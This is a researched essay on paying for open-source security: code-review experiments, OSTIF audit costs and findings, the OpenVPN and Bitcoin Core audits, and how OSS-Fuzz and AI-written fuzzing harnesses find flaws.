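Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether it helps to tell reviewers to look for security flaws. They gave 150 people, mostly professional software engineers, a code change with two vulnerabilities. One was an error message that gave away sensitive information, and the other was a weak encryption algorithm. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

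| Group | Instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Review the code |
| 2 | Review it for security |
| 3 | Review it for security, using a general security checklist |
| 4 | Review it for security, using a short checklist written for this code and its flaws |

Telling people to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. If this is a ratio of probabilities, people without the instruction found the flaws less than one time in eight. If it is an odds ratio, which researchers often report in this kind of study, it could mean a rise from 20 percent to 67 percent. Either way, the effect is very large for one extra instruction.

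Braz and colleagues describe an older experiment with 40 students that had a similar result for writing code. Half of the students had to build a way to store passwords, and the other half had to build a secure way. Nobody in the first group stored the passwords securely, but 12 of the 20 students in the second achieved at least some security.

These results help explain how Heartbleed, a memory error, got past the OpenSSL developer who approved it. Reviewers of everyday changes mostly want to know whether the code works. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), which draws on ten interviews and 182 survey responses, found that most developers didn't mention security as a focus of their reviews. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (2023), by Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, examined review comments in OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers raised many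 kinds of security concern, but they discussed memory errors less often than one would expect from the projects' past vulnerabilities.

A commissioned audit solves this problem almost automatically, since the auditors are told to look for security flaws. That instruction may be a large part of what the client is buying. But iSEC's engineers had it, so its absence can't explain why they missed the flaws Forshaw found.

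Neither checklist improved on the plain instruction, even though the researchers had written one specifically for the flaws in the code. The participants who still missed a flaw may have lacked the knowledge to recognise it, in which case a reminder to look wouldn't help. A checklist for TrueCrypt might have included "make sure that drive letters are handled safely", and an auditor who trusted the Windows function would have ticked the box. Braz and colleagues tested only two flaws in a short online task, though, so checklists may be more useful in a long audit, where people get tired and forget things.

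### Why ten reviewers can miss what one finds

If one reviewer is likely to miss a flaw, hiring more should help. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of finding a given flaw, independently of the others. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, and k reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k.

If p is 30 percent, one reviewer misses the flaw 70 percent of the time, but ten reviewers all miss it only 3 percent of the time. On this calculation, a funder could make almost any program safe by paying for enough mediocre reviews.

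The trouble is that flaws differ. Suppose that half of them are easy, so that each reviewer finds them 55 percent of the time, and half are hard, so that each reviewer finds them 5 percent of the time. The average is still 30 percent, and one reviewer does exactly as well as before. But extra reviewers help much less:

| Reviewers | Flaws missed if all are equally hard | Flaws missed if half are easy and half hard |
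|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |

In the last column, ten reviewers find practically all of the easy flaws but miss 60 percent of the hard ones. They will mostly report the same flaws, which may mislead the client into thinking there is little left to find.

Real reviewers are also alike for reasons unrelated to the code. They learn from the same books, use the same tools and pick up the same assumptions, such as the one about the Windows function. The two phases of the TrueCrypt audit even shared a company and a person. NCC Group's cryptography team had grown partly out of iSEC, and Tom Ritter was the contact for the client in Phase I and one of the three engineers in Phase II.

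It is also easy to overestimate k by counting audits without checking their scopes. TrueCrypt had two audits, but the drive-letter code was in scope for only the first, and hidden volumes were in scope for neither.

A different kind of reviewer can therefore help more than several extra ones of the same kind. In the example with easy and hard flaws, five ordinary reviewers miss 40 percent. Replacing one of them with a specialist who finds half of the hard flaws and 55 percent of the easy ones cuts the share the group misses to 21 percent, which is better than ten ordinary reviewers. Forshaw was this kind of specialist. Before he explained the flaw in TrueCrypt, he had written about how Windows handles symbolic links, the technical name for the signposts.

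A funder can't easily choose the right specialist, because nobody knows which expertise a flaw requires until someone has found it. But a funder can hire a different firm for the next audit and tell it what the last firm skipped. Balducci and colleagues made this easier by listing, at the end of their report, three parts of the code that they thought needed a closer look.

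## Audit programmes: costs and findings across many projects

OpenSSL and TrueCrypt were famous before anyone audited them, so their audits may not be typical. Funders have since paid for audits of many less famous projects, often several at a time. OSTIF, the non-profit behind the VeraCrypt audit and two of the OpenSSL audits, has arranged many of these. It publishes yearly totals, which give a rough idea of what an audit costs and finds.

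### How OSTIF runs an audit

OSTIF's staff hire outside firms to review the code. Montazery compared OSTIF to a film director, who needn't be an expert in lighting or costumes but makes sure the film gets finished. Somebody has to find auditors, compare their proposals, negotiate contracts and keep everyone talking. Many open projects are run by individuals without a company or even a bank account, who would struggle to hire auditors even if they had the money.

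ISC's *Kea and Stork Projects Audited* describes this process from the maintainers' side. ISC makes open networking software, including Kea, which assigns addresses to the computers on a network, and Stork, which lets administrators manage Kea through a web page. ISC went to OSTIF in mid-2025 with a grant from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

Funders usually choose the projects, but Montazery said that OSTIF has started to identify some candidates itself. He also said he would like a fund for small projects that nobody thinks of as critical, such as xz before its backdoor.

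The next step is to agree on a scope. ISC asked for a close look at where Kea exchanges data with other systems and how Stork protects passwords and other secrets. The scope strongly affects the price. In one OSTIF example, a firm quoted $143,000 for an audit without being told what to concentrate on. After OSTIF set the scope and negotiated a discount, the audit cost $71,000. Some of that saving presumably came from reviewing less code.

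OSTIF then looks for a suitable firm. Based on its first 50 audits, it advises against choosing by price and recommends picking a team that wants to work on the project, because interested engineers follow up leads that others would drop. For Kea, it recommended Ada Logics, a fuzzing specialist, because ISC had never had time to set up fuzzing. For Stork, it recommended 7ASecurity, whose engineers attack a running web application while consulting its source code.

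Ada Logics reported six informational issues in Kea and left behind a working fuzzing setup. 7ASecurity reported seven potential vulnerabilities in Stork and rated two of them high. ISC fixed all seven. 7ASecurity checked the fixes and withheld its report until ISC had released the corrected version in February 2026. ISC decided that none of the seven met its requirements for a CVE, so an audit programme's count would include two high-severity findings that a count of CVEs would miss.

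### What $2.8 million bought

In 2025 OSTIF published 24 audits with a total of 231 findings, according to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report*. Of these, 16 were critical or high, 34 medium, and 181 low or informational. The year's funding was $2.8 million, which gives these averages:

$2.8 million / 24 = about $117,000 per audit

$2.8 million / 231 = about $12,000 per finding

$2.8 million / 16 = $175,000 per critical or high finding

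These are upper bounds on what funders paid to find the flaws, because the money also covered OSTIF's 13 percent overhead, scoping, help with fixes, new fuzzing harnesses and the administration of each audit. Some may also have gone to unpublished audits, since 25 engagements were under way in January 2026. OSTIF counts 49 projects that got a direct security review during the year, which works out to only $57,000 per project.

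The totals, however, leave out the hours that maintainers spent answering auditors' questions and writing fixes. Audit firms also typically charge OSTIF 30 to 40 percent less than usual for labour, according to *2024*, OSTIF's review of that year, so a company that hired the same people directly might pay more.

The averages are hard to compare across years. In 2024 OSTIF had $1.85 million for 60 audits, or about $31,000 each. The nearly fourfold rise in the average over a year overstates the change in price, because the 60 included unfinished audits and 25 of the 2024 projects got only a lightweight review. OSTIF also gave an average cost of $3,700 for each flaw found and fixed or new testing tool in 2024.

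Severe flaws may have become more expensive to find. OSTIF's first 50 or so audits cost just under $3 million and found over 130 vulnerabilities that either received a CVE or were rated high or critical. That is about $23,000 each, compared with $175,000 in the later projects. The earlier count includes CVEs of any severity, so the real gap is smaller than it looks, and the later projects may have had fewer severe flaws to find.

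Maintainers fixed all 50 of the 2025 findings rated medium or higher and 80 percent of the others. That is about 84 percent overall, although OSTIF reports over 98 percent on its website. Even the lower figure is good evidence that these audits lead to fixes.

### Programmes for Germany and the CNCF

OSTIF publishes separate results for two large funders. One is the Sovereign Tech Agency, through which the German government pays for work on open code. The other is the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open projects for running software across many computers. OSTIF's report on the German programme covers two years, while OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2025) covers roughly one. The averages in this table are simple divisions of their totals:

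| | All OSTIF, 2025 | Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024–2025 | CNCF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.8 million | $642,000 | over $500,000 |
| Published audits | 24 | 9 | 8 |
| Findings | 231 | 66 | 112 |
| Critical or high | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost per audit | $117,000 | $71,000 | $63,000 |
| Cost per finding | $12,000 | $9,700 | $4,500 |
| Cost per critical or high finding | $175,000 | $107,000 | $38,000 |

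Adding the columns together would count some audits twice. Subtracting the German and CNCF figures from OSTIF's total doesn't work either, because those two programmes have 19 critical or high findings between them, more than the 16 in the total. The CNCF report includes an audit from December 2024, and probably some unpublished ones, since the eight audits it describes account for only 72 of the 112 findings. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 60 audits and other engagements, but OpenSSF has paid for OSTIF audits before, so these may overlap too.

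The CNCF seems to pay little more than a third of what Germany pays per severe finding, but this doesn't show that its audits are better value. Some of the German money paid for work that produces few findings itself. In LLVM, a set of tools that turn source code into runnable programs, the team repaired and extended the existing fuzzing, increasing its coverage from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines of code. Cost per finding also understates the value of auditing good code. In two German-funded networking libraries, nghttp3 and ngtcp2, the auditors found only three informational issues.

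The numbers are also small enough that one project can change the results a lot. Five of the nine German-funded audits found nothing of critical or high severity, and three of the six severe findings were in conda-forge, a large collection of software packages. Leaving out conda-forge raises the cost per severe finding from $107,000 to about $190,000, assuming its audit cost the average amount.

The CNCF has an advantage over most outside funders because it can withhold a status that maintainers want. A project seeking "graduated" status, which signals to users that it is mature, is expected to complete an audit and fix the problems, though the CNCF can't order maintainers to do so. The CNCF also hosts the projects, so its money is closer to publisher-paid review than Germany's is.

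### OpenVPN: a critical flaw after two audits

A team of four from the company Security Research Labs spent 16 weeks examining the upcoming version 2.7 of OpenVPN, a program for making private connections over public networks. The German fund and the Open Technology Fund paid for the audit. The team reported 18 findings, of which one was critical, four medium, nine low and four informational, according to team member Heuse in *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit*. A critical flaw had seemed unlikely because auditors had reported mostly minor issues in 2017 and 2023, and Google's fuzzing service had tested the program for years.

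The critical flaw was in a check that is meant to stop strangers from using up the server's memory. Anyone can send a server a message with a false return address. OpenVPN's server therefore replies to each new visitor with a code, calculated partly from the visitor's address, and should set up a connection only when the visitor sends the code back. A visitor who gave a false address never receives the code, so they should be unable to return it.

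More than one code can be valid at a time, so the server compares the returned code with each valid one and should accept it if any of them matches. The comparison function gives 0 for a match, but OpenVPN's code treated every result except 0 as a match. The server therefore accepted a code if it differed from at least one valid code.

Suppose 51 and 52 are both valid. An honest visitor returns 52, and the server lets them in because 52 differs from 51. An attacker who makes up 99 gets in for the same reason. The attacker can repeat this from thousands of false addresses, without a password, until the server can't handle any more connections.

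Like the faulty loop in the imaginary certificate library, this mistake caused no trouble for honest users. It had been in the code since May 2022, so it was there during the 2023 audit, though it may have been outside that audit's scope. To spot it, someone had to know what the line was meant to do. Fuzzing was unlikely to catch it because fuzzers mostly watch for crashes, and the server didn't crash when it accepted a wrong code. Some of OpenVPN's fuzzing harnesses had also stopped compiling.

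Heuse gives much of the credit to the team's mix of skills and to the threat model they wrote before reading any code, which identified where an attacker would probably start. More than a third of the findings were in a Windows service that has full control of the computer but takes requests from ordinary users. Two of the four team members studied it as closely as other auditors study encryption. As with TrueCrypt's Windows driver, specialist knowledge seems to have helped. But Heuse works for the firm he is praising, and he acknowledges that the Windows code was new, so earlier auditors had no chance to find those flaws.

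OpenVPN's developers fixed 14 of the 18 issues during the audit and all the important ones before releasing version 2.7.

### Bitcoin Core: 100 days and no serious flaws

The first public outside audit of Bitcoin Core, the main software that runs the Bitcoin network, had a very different result. Three engineers from Quarkslab spent a total of 100 working days on it between May and September 2025. They reported two low-severity findings and 13 informational ones, none of which counted as a vulnerability under Bitcoin Core's rules.

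Brink, a non-profit that supports Bitcoin developers, funded the audit. Brink (2025) wrote that it wanted a search for flaws, not a certificate, but it also took the result as confirmation that the code was mature and exceptionally well tested. That may be right, since many of Bitcoin Core's developers have funding and the network holds an enormous amount of money. However, Quarkslab concentrated on how computers in the network communicate. It spent only about a third of its time reading code and the rest on testing, including new fuzzing harnesses for situations that nobody had fuzzed before.

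Bitcoin Core's developers fixed a high-severity memory flaw in a version released in April 2025, the month before Quarkslab's audit started, and disclosed it in May 2026 (The Block, *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high-severity memory bug months before public disclosure*, 2026). Cory Fields had found the flaw and reported it privately, according to Bitcoin Optech (2026). Quarkslab therefore did not miss this flaw, but its good result applies to code from which others had already removed at least one serious flaw. If Brink had paid for the same audit a year earlier, the result might have been much worse.

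### Mozilla, the EU and false alarms

Other organisations had tried to fund audits on a large scale soon after Heartbleed. In 2016 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, set up the Secure Open Source fund with an initial $500,000. The fund paid security firms to audit open projects, worked with maintainers on the fixes and then paid for a check that the fixes worked. Three trial audits found 43 bugs, one of them critical.

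The European Union's first attempt, FOSSA, went less smoothly. Two members of the European Parliament, Julia Reda and Max Andersson, proposed it after Heartbleed and Shellshock, as part of a €1 million project. Some of the money paid for a study of methods, and some for audits of two programs the public chose in a vote, the password manager KeePass and the Apache web server. The European Commission hired the Spanish company Everis to audit Apache.

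Van Gulik (2016) described the result on the Apache blog. Everis's first draft contained many false positives and focused heavily on obscure tools, including one for building Apache on OS/2, an operating system from the 1980s. Apache's developers had to help Everis improve the report. None of the vulnerabilities in the report was severe enough for them to handle privately.

He complained mainly about reports that come straight from automated scanners. Suppose a program asks for memory through a function that shuts the program down if none is left. A scanner may warn that the program never checks whether it got the memory. The warning is wrong, because the program would already have stopped if the request had failed. A maintainer who adds the check anyway makes the code longer and harder to understand, which can introduce a real flaw.

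Van Gulik described sorting through thousands of false positives to find one real problem. If a maintainer needs ten minutes to dismiss each one, dismissing 1,000 takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work that could have been spent on known problems. In van Gulik's view, an audit improves security only if the flaws it finds are worth more than the work it displaces. He also wrote that openness "does not magically give us access to a lot of the right eyeballs".

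He was writing on behalf of a project that had just received a poor report, and Apache was a difficult choice for a pilot because many people had already tested it. But his objection applies to any programme that measures success by the number of findings. OSTIF seems to have learned the same lesson. Montazery said that early audit programmes did badly because they copied commercial audits, and that auditors of open code should supply fixes and evidence as well as a list of problems.

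### Do funded projects have fewer flaws?

Totals from audit programmes can't show what would have happened without the money. To find out, researchers need to compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones.

For DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, studied 1,000 of the most popular packages in each of two collections, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. They recorded whether each project had money from sources such as GitHub Sponsors, Open Collective or Tidelift. They then ran Scorecard, an automated tool that rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10 by checking, for example, whether it uses fuzzing and has a security policy.

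The researchers said that more money "kind of" means better security. Python projects with the most helpful kinds of funding scored about one point higher than unfunded ones, or slightly more. In npm, some kinds of funding made no apparent difference. Projects with several funders tended to score higher in both Python and npm.

One problem, which they acknowledge, is that well-run projects may find it easier to attract money. Suppose 50 well-run projects score 7 and 50 badly run ones score 5, and funders support 40 of the well-run projects and 10 of the others. Even if the money changes nothing, the funded projects will average 6.6 and the unfunded ones 5.4. That gap of 1.2 points is about as large as the gaps in the Python data.

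Tidelift's result is partly automatic. It requires the projects it pays to have a security policy, and Scorecard gives points for having one.

Even if money did cause the higher scores, they reflect good practices, which don't guarantee fewer flaws. OpenVPN was in Google's fuzzing service, a practice of the sort Scorecard rewards, while its server was accepting any code a stranger made up. The auditors found that flaw and the developers fixed it, but the fix need not have changed the score. The Atlantic Council's researchers say an audit would probably not raise a project's score directly. Their study is about general funding, so it offers almost no evidence about whether audits work.

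Domenech Burin's *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) dealt better with cause and effect. She works for the Sovereign Tech Agency and studied four projects that its main fund had supported, with 12 code repositories between them. To estimate what the projects would have done without the money, she combined data from 62 unfunded repositories, weighted to match how active the funded ones had been before they received it.

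Funding increased the number of recorded code changes by about 144 percent and newly opened issues, such as bug reports and requests, by 249 percent. She found no significant effect on the number of issues closed, and concluded that there was no evidence of faster progress on the backlog. But her best estimate was an increase of about 127 percent, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero, so the money may well have helped. The number of contributors hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring because Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues (2024) raise the risk in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* that paying some people drives volunteers away.

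Domenech Burin measured activity, and more activity can mean more new flaws as well as more fixes. She thought the best comparison would be with projects that narrowly missed funding because money was short. The agency has a list of these, but those projects hadn't agreed to let researchers use their data. An audit programme could run the same test by auditing a randomly chosen half of a shortlist and later paying a new team to search all the projects for flaws.

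### How funders' choices affect the results

No programme chooses projects at random. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) covers all 68 funding decisions that the Sovereign Tech Agency and OpenSSF had listed on their websites by late November 2024. Package managers and other parts of the software supply chain were the most common recipients, with 25. Fourteen of the decisions included audits, and OpenSSF funded 11 of them.

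Both funders said they supported critical projects, but it wasn't clear how they decided what was critical. OpenSSF's working group on the question emphasised popularity and how much other software depends on a project. By that standard, some software that directs internet traffic would rank low, although the internet can't work without it. Ruohonen and colleagues also noticed that OpenSSF had funded the Linux kernel, which has close ties to OpenSSF's parent, the Linux Foundation. They suggest that such funders may have conflicts of interest, though they don't accuse anyone of favouritism.

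A funder's choice of projects can bias audit results in either direction. Auditors will find fewer flaws than in ordinary code if the funder picks famous projects, which many people have already searched, and more if it picks neglected ones. Auditors also concentrate on the riskiest parts of a program, so we can't assume that the rest has as many flaws per line.

The high fix rate is probably biased too. Audits require maintainers' cooperation, and those who agree to one are likely to have some time and interest. A project whose only maintainer has stopped answering email may need an audit more, but few of the problems found would be fixed. DFRLab points out that poorly staffed projects may also be unable to apply for money.

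Funders knew little about what their money had achieved. OpenSSF described its evaluation as "largely anecdotal", and Ruohonen and colleagues found nothing on the Sovereign Tech Agency's website about checking projects after the funding ended. Domenech Burin's study has since provided some of the missing information.

### After the auditors leave

If developers replace a fifth of the code every year, about half of what the auditors read is gone after three years. OSTIF says that projects it audits more than once tend to have less severe findings the second time. But OpenVPN's most serious finding came in its third audit.

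Users can also be slow to install fixes. Bitcoin Core's developers disclosed the memory flaw in 2026, more than a year after fixing it. The Block quoted one estimate that roughly 43 percent of the computers on the network may still have been running an older version at the time.

Auditors therefore try to leave behind tools that keep testing new code, but these tools need maintenance too. LLVM's fuzzing had broken down before its audit, so the team first had to fix it. Heuse and his colleagues moved OpenVPN's fuzzing harnesses into the project's own repository, where an automatic check now builds them along with the rest of the code, so the developers should notice if one stops working.

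Van Gulik wrote in 2016 that fuzzing is valuable only if it continues for a long time and plenty of people analyse the results and update the tests. A budget for a single audit pays for the fuzzing harnesses, but not for the years of computing and triage that follow.

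## OSS-Fuzz: automated testing at Google's expense

OSS-Fuzz supplies those years of computing for free. Google launched the service in December 2016, and by 2025 it had helped about 1,000 open projects, several times as many as OSTIF's audits have. Google doesn't own most of this code, so the service counts as third-party funding. But Google relies on a lot of open software, so, like the bank in Varian's model, it has its own reasons to pay.

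### How a fuzzer finds a flaw

Purely random data is a poor test of most programs, because nearly all of it fails the first check and goes no further. OSS-Fuzz uses coverage-guided fuzzers, which keep track of the code that each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Start with a pool of sample inputs and record which code they reach.
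2. Pick an input from the pool and change it slightly.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the program fails, report the failure and the input that caused it.
5. If it doesn't fail but reaches code that no earlier input reached, add the input to the pool.
6. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

Suppose a program reads luggage labels, which all start with L. If the second character is X and the third is Q, the program copies the rest of the label into a space that holds eight characters. The programmer forgot to check that the rest will fit.

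The fuzzer starts with one sample label, "LAARome", which the program reads without trouble. Most small changes to it reach no new code, but one of them produces "LXARome". The program still works normally, but this label passes the check for X and reaches the check for Q, so the fuzzer keeps it. A later change turns it into "LXQRome", which reaches the copying code. Only four characters follow the Q, so they fit. The fuzzer keeps this label too and eventually repeats "Rome", making "LXQRomeRomeRome". The program now copies 12 characters into a space for eight.

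The search is practical because the fuzzer keeps labels that are partly correct. Each character has 256 possible values, so guessing the X and the Q together would take about 65,000 attempts on average, while guessing them one after the other takes about 512. Five letters would take about a trillion attempts together, or about 1,280 one after the other. A checksum tests a whole file in one step, so the fuzzer has no partly correct answers to keep. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* therefore recommends removing checksums from code before fuzzing it.

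The last four characters of the long label overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and the program may keep running with no sign of a problem. To expose such errors, OSS-Fuzz builds programs with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. Heartbleed was also a memory error, and people now use it to demonstrate fuzzing.

### What Google provides and what it needs from projects

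Maintainers can run a fuzzer themselves, but OSS-Fuzz supplies many computers and automates much of the routine work. It builds the current version of each project and fuzzes it daily. When a program fails, the system checks whether it has already reported the same bug, shortens the input that caused the failure as far as it can, and finds which recent changes introduced the problem. It then sends the maintainers a private report and later reruns the input to check their fix.

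These reports avoid much of the trouble van Gulik had with automated scanners, because each includes an input that makes the program fail, and the maintainer can usually try that input themselves.

According to Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, OSS-Fuzz makes a bug public after 90 days or once the fix is out, whichever comes first. Maintainers can get up to 14 more days if they have already scheduled a release. The same deadline applies to salaried teams and volunteers.

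Projects have to provide the fuzzing harnesses, and maintainers have to fix the bugs. A harness for the luggage program would pass the fuzzer's output straight to the function that reads labels. According to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), the harness for libpng, an image library, loads and processes PNG files that the fuzzer generates. Writing a good harness takes a lot of effort and knowledge of the program, because the fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches.

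Google's *Accepting New Projects* requires projects to have a large user base or an important role in the world's IT infrastructure, so an obscure library may have no better chance with OSS-Fuzz than with an audit fund.

Google pays people to integrate open-source projects into OSS-Fuzz. In 2017 it paid $1,000 for an initial harness and up to $20,000 for an "ideal integration" (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). A quarter of the $20,000 required efficient harnesses that reached more than 80 percent of the code. By February 2023 Google had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors (Google, *Taking the next step*, 2023), an average of roughly $9,000 each. It then raised the maximum for each new project to $30,000 (SecurityWeek, *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*).

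Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* also offer up to $1,000 for every 10 percent increase in the code that a project's harnesses reach, with a limit of $5,000 per project. If Joan improved the harnesses for somebody else's library, she could claim the reward even if the fuzzer found nothing. Google can measure how much more code a harness reaches, whereas Sardonix couldn't easily tell careful work from skimming.

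The money has had a limited effect, though. Only about a third of the projects studied in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) had harnesses that reached more than half of their code. Still, Google seems to prefer paying for this kind of work. In October 2026 it suspended a separate bounty for flaws in its own open projects because of a flood of invalid automated reports, and suggested its Patch Rewards Program as one alternative (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had set up the OSS-Fuzz rewards as part of that program.

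### Thousands of bugs, few CVEs

Chang and colleagues report that after five months, OSS-Fuzz was running 10 trillion test inputs a day. The table compares their bug count with later totals from Google (2018), Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) and the project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. The August 2023 total comes from *Not In My Git Yard*.

| Date | Projects | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities |
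| November 2018 | Not given | Over 9,000 bugs |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | Over 10,000 vulnerabilities fixed |
| November 2024 | Not given | Over 11,000 vulnerabilities fixed |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | Over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs found and fixed |

OSS-Fuzz's page still gave the May 2025 totals in 2026, although GitHub puts the number of enrolled projects at more than 1,300.

OSS-Fuzz's total of 13,000 can't be compared directly with the roughly 800 fixed vulnerabilities that OSTIF's audits had led to by 2026, because the two counts measure different things. In its first announcement, Google called the vulnerabilities "potential", a useful caution that later totals left out. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported in 316 projects by October 2020 and could link only 98 to CVEs. Many others may have deserved a CVE, since maintainers don't always know how to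 request one or want to.

About 52 percent of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found were of types that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory. This can be serious for a server but often matters little on a laptop. Another 14 percent could expose data in memory, as Heartbleed did. Only 2 percent were like the one in the luggage program, where data overflows the space set aside for it and may let an attacker run their own code, but that still amounts to 438 dangerous bugs found in under five years.

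### Detection in days, with exceptions

Half of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz could trace to a particular set of changes were found within five days of entering the code, whereas Heartbleed went undetected for 27 months. This comparison makes fuzzing look better than it is, because the five-day median excludes bugs that the fuzzers missed, such as a flaw that sits in the code for 20 years without making a fuzzed program fail.

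Fast detection matters most for new code. Görz and colleagues cite research by Zhu and Böhme showing that after a project joins OSS-Fuzz, the fuzzers find a burst of old bugs, then continue to find new ones at a steady rate. About 77 percent of these come from recent changes. OSS-Fuzz is therefore good at finding bugs in new code, which auditors can't do once their contract ends.

Maintainers mostly kept up with the reports. The median time to a fix was 5.3 days. Developers fixed about 71 percent of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues's data within 90 days and another 8 percent later. The remaining 22 percent were still open when the researchers collected the data, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days.

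Many of the unfixed bugs were ones that developers couldn't reliably reproduce. These made up 13 percent of all bugs, and developers left 86 percent of them unfixed, compared with 12 percent of the rest. Developers fixed the dangerous overflows faster than most other bugs, in a median of 2.8 days.

Judging by these figures, a cheaper way of finding flaws doesn't have to leave unpaid maintainers with a growing pile of work, at least when reports arrive with a working test and without duplicates. But the projects had chosen to join and had many users, so they were probably better staffed than most. Reports also tended to come in bursts, and a team that can handle five bugs a month may struggle with 50 in a week.

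### GStreamer's 29 flaws

Many Linux desktops use GStreamer to play media files and draw the thumbnails in folders. By December 2024 it had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. That month a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, whose job is to find flaws in open code, reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it.

GitHub's explanation is that GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which together reached about 19 percent of its code, so seven years of computing had gone into testing the same small part of the program. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the harnesses for the compression library bzip2 reached 93 percent of that library's code.

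GStreamer's main problem was too little of the skilled work needed to make good use of the machines Google had offered for free, rather than fuzzing itself. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* explains that the usual approach of collecting sample files and altering them works badly for media, so the researcher wrote a program that generates MP4 files for testing. In March 2026 a security researcher who posts as Solar Designer passed on news of more than ten further CVEs to a security mailing list (Solar Designer (2026), in *10+ CVEs in GStreamer*).

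GitHub's researcher thinks enrolment can make things worse by giving developers false confidence. They may feel Google is protecting their project and stop thinking about it, even if the project no longer builds and OSS-Fuzz isn't testing it.

Good coverage figures for a project can also mislead. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had 16 harnesses that reached about 60 percent of its code. The Ubuntu document viewers that use Poppler also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an old rival of PDF, but DjVuLibre wasn't part of the OSS-Fuzz setup. The researcher found a critical flaw in it, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file.

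### Do harnesses wear out?

A harness may stop working as the program it tests changes. To find out how often this happens, Görz and colleagues examined up to eight years of OSS-Fuzz records for each of 342 C or C++ projects, covering 9,609 harness versions.

On average, harnesses that nobody updated kept reaching nearly the same share of the code for years, and kept finding bugs at a similar rate for each line that developers changed. In roughly 5 percent of cases, however, coverage fell by more than five percentage points within six months of the last update. The averages leave out harnesses that had broken completely. Eighteen percent of project-days had no coverage report, mostly because the project had failed to build.

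In late 2022, part of the OSS-Fuzz setup for the networking tool curl stopped building because of a problem with OpenSSL, one of its dependencies. Some harnesses still worked, so OSS-Fuzz didn't report a failure, and curl's fuzzing was largely ineffective for about a year. Its developers didn't notice until a security review revealed the problem, which they fixed in early 2024. The researchers have since added warnings to OSS-Fuzz's companion tool for missing harnesses and sudden falls in coverage, but maintainers still have to open a page to see them.

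Low coverage from the start is a more common problem than decay. In July 2025, 1,665 of the 1,957 harnesses for which the same companion tool had data reached less than 30 percent of the code they could in principle have reached. Updating harnesses helps, since the researchers found a burst of new bugs in the days after a typical update.

### Flaws that don't make a program fail

Fuzzing would miss some flaws even with a perfect set of harnesses. GitHub gives the example of a small web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number chosen by the visitor. If the visitor chooses 4,312, the server divides by zero and crashes. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying that number, yet a coverage report would have marked the line as tested.

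Other flaws take more data or time to trigger than fuzzers typically allow. One in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, appears only with an input of more than two gigabytes, while the widely used fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers typically limit each run to a few milliseconds so they can make a huge number of attempts.

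Fuzzers have the most trouble finding flaws that make a program do the wrong thing without failing. The loop in the imaginary certificate library accepts a forged chain and carries on normally, just as OpenVPN's server accepted made-up codes and kept running. A backdoor like the one in xz is also designed to run without failing.

A programmer can sometimes get around this by writing a check into the harness. For the certificate library, the harness could also pass every chain to a second, independent library and deliberately crash if the two disagree. When the fuzzer altered the fifth signature of a genuine chain, the faulty library would accept the chain, the second would reject it, and the harness would crash. OSS-Fuzz found an arithmetic mistake in OpenSSL in its first months, so fuzzing can catch some wrong answers. But such a check requires either a person who knows the right answer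 or another program that can compute it, and for many security rules neither exists.

Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that a smaller share of the bugs OSS-Fuzz detected in Rust and Python projects were vulnerabilities than in projects in other languages, though those vulnerabilities were more often critical. Bugs in Python projects also took longer to detect.

### Harnesses written by AI

If a shortage of harnesses is the main limit on OSS-Fuzz, writing them automatically should help a lot. Google started trying this with large language models in 2023. It divided the work into five steps: drafting a harness, getting it to compile, running it and correcting obvious mistakes, running it for longer and triaging any crashes, and fixing the vulnerabilities. At first the model handled only the first two steps, but by November 2024 it could do the first four.

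By then, AI-written harnesses had reached over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. They had also found 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, where Google estimated it had probably been for two decades. Google said none of the existing human-written harnesses could have found it. If that estimate is right, the flaw was also present during the audits by NCC Group and Quarkslab, though it may have been outside their scope.

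Another of the 26 flaws was in cJSON, a small library for reading data files. A human had already written a harness for the function that contained the flaw, but the AI-written harness used the function differently. An additional harness can therefore be useful even when coverage figures look complete, much as a second auditor with different habits can be.

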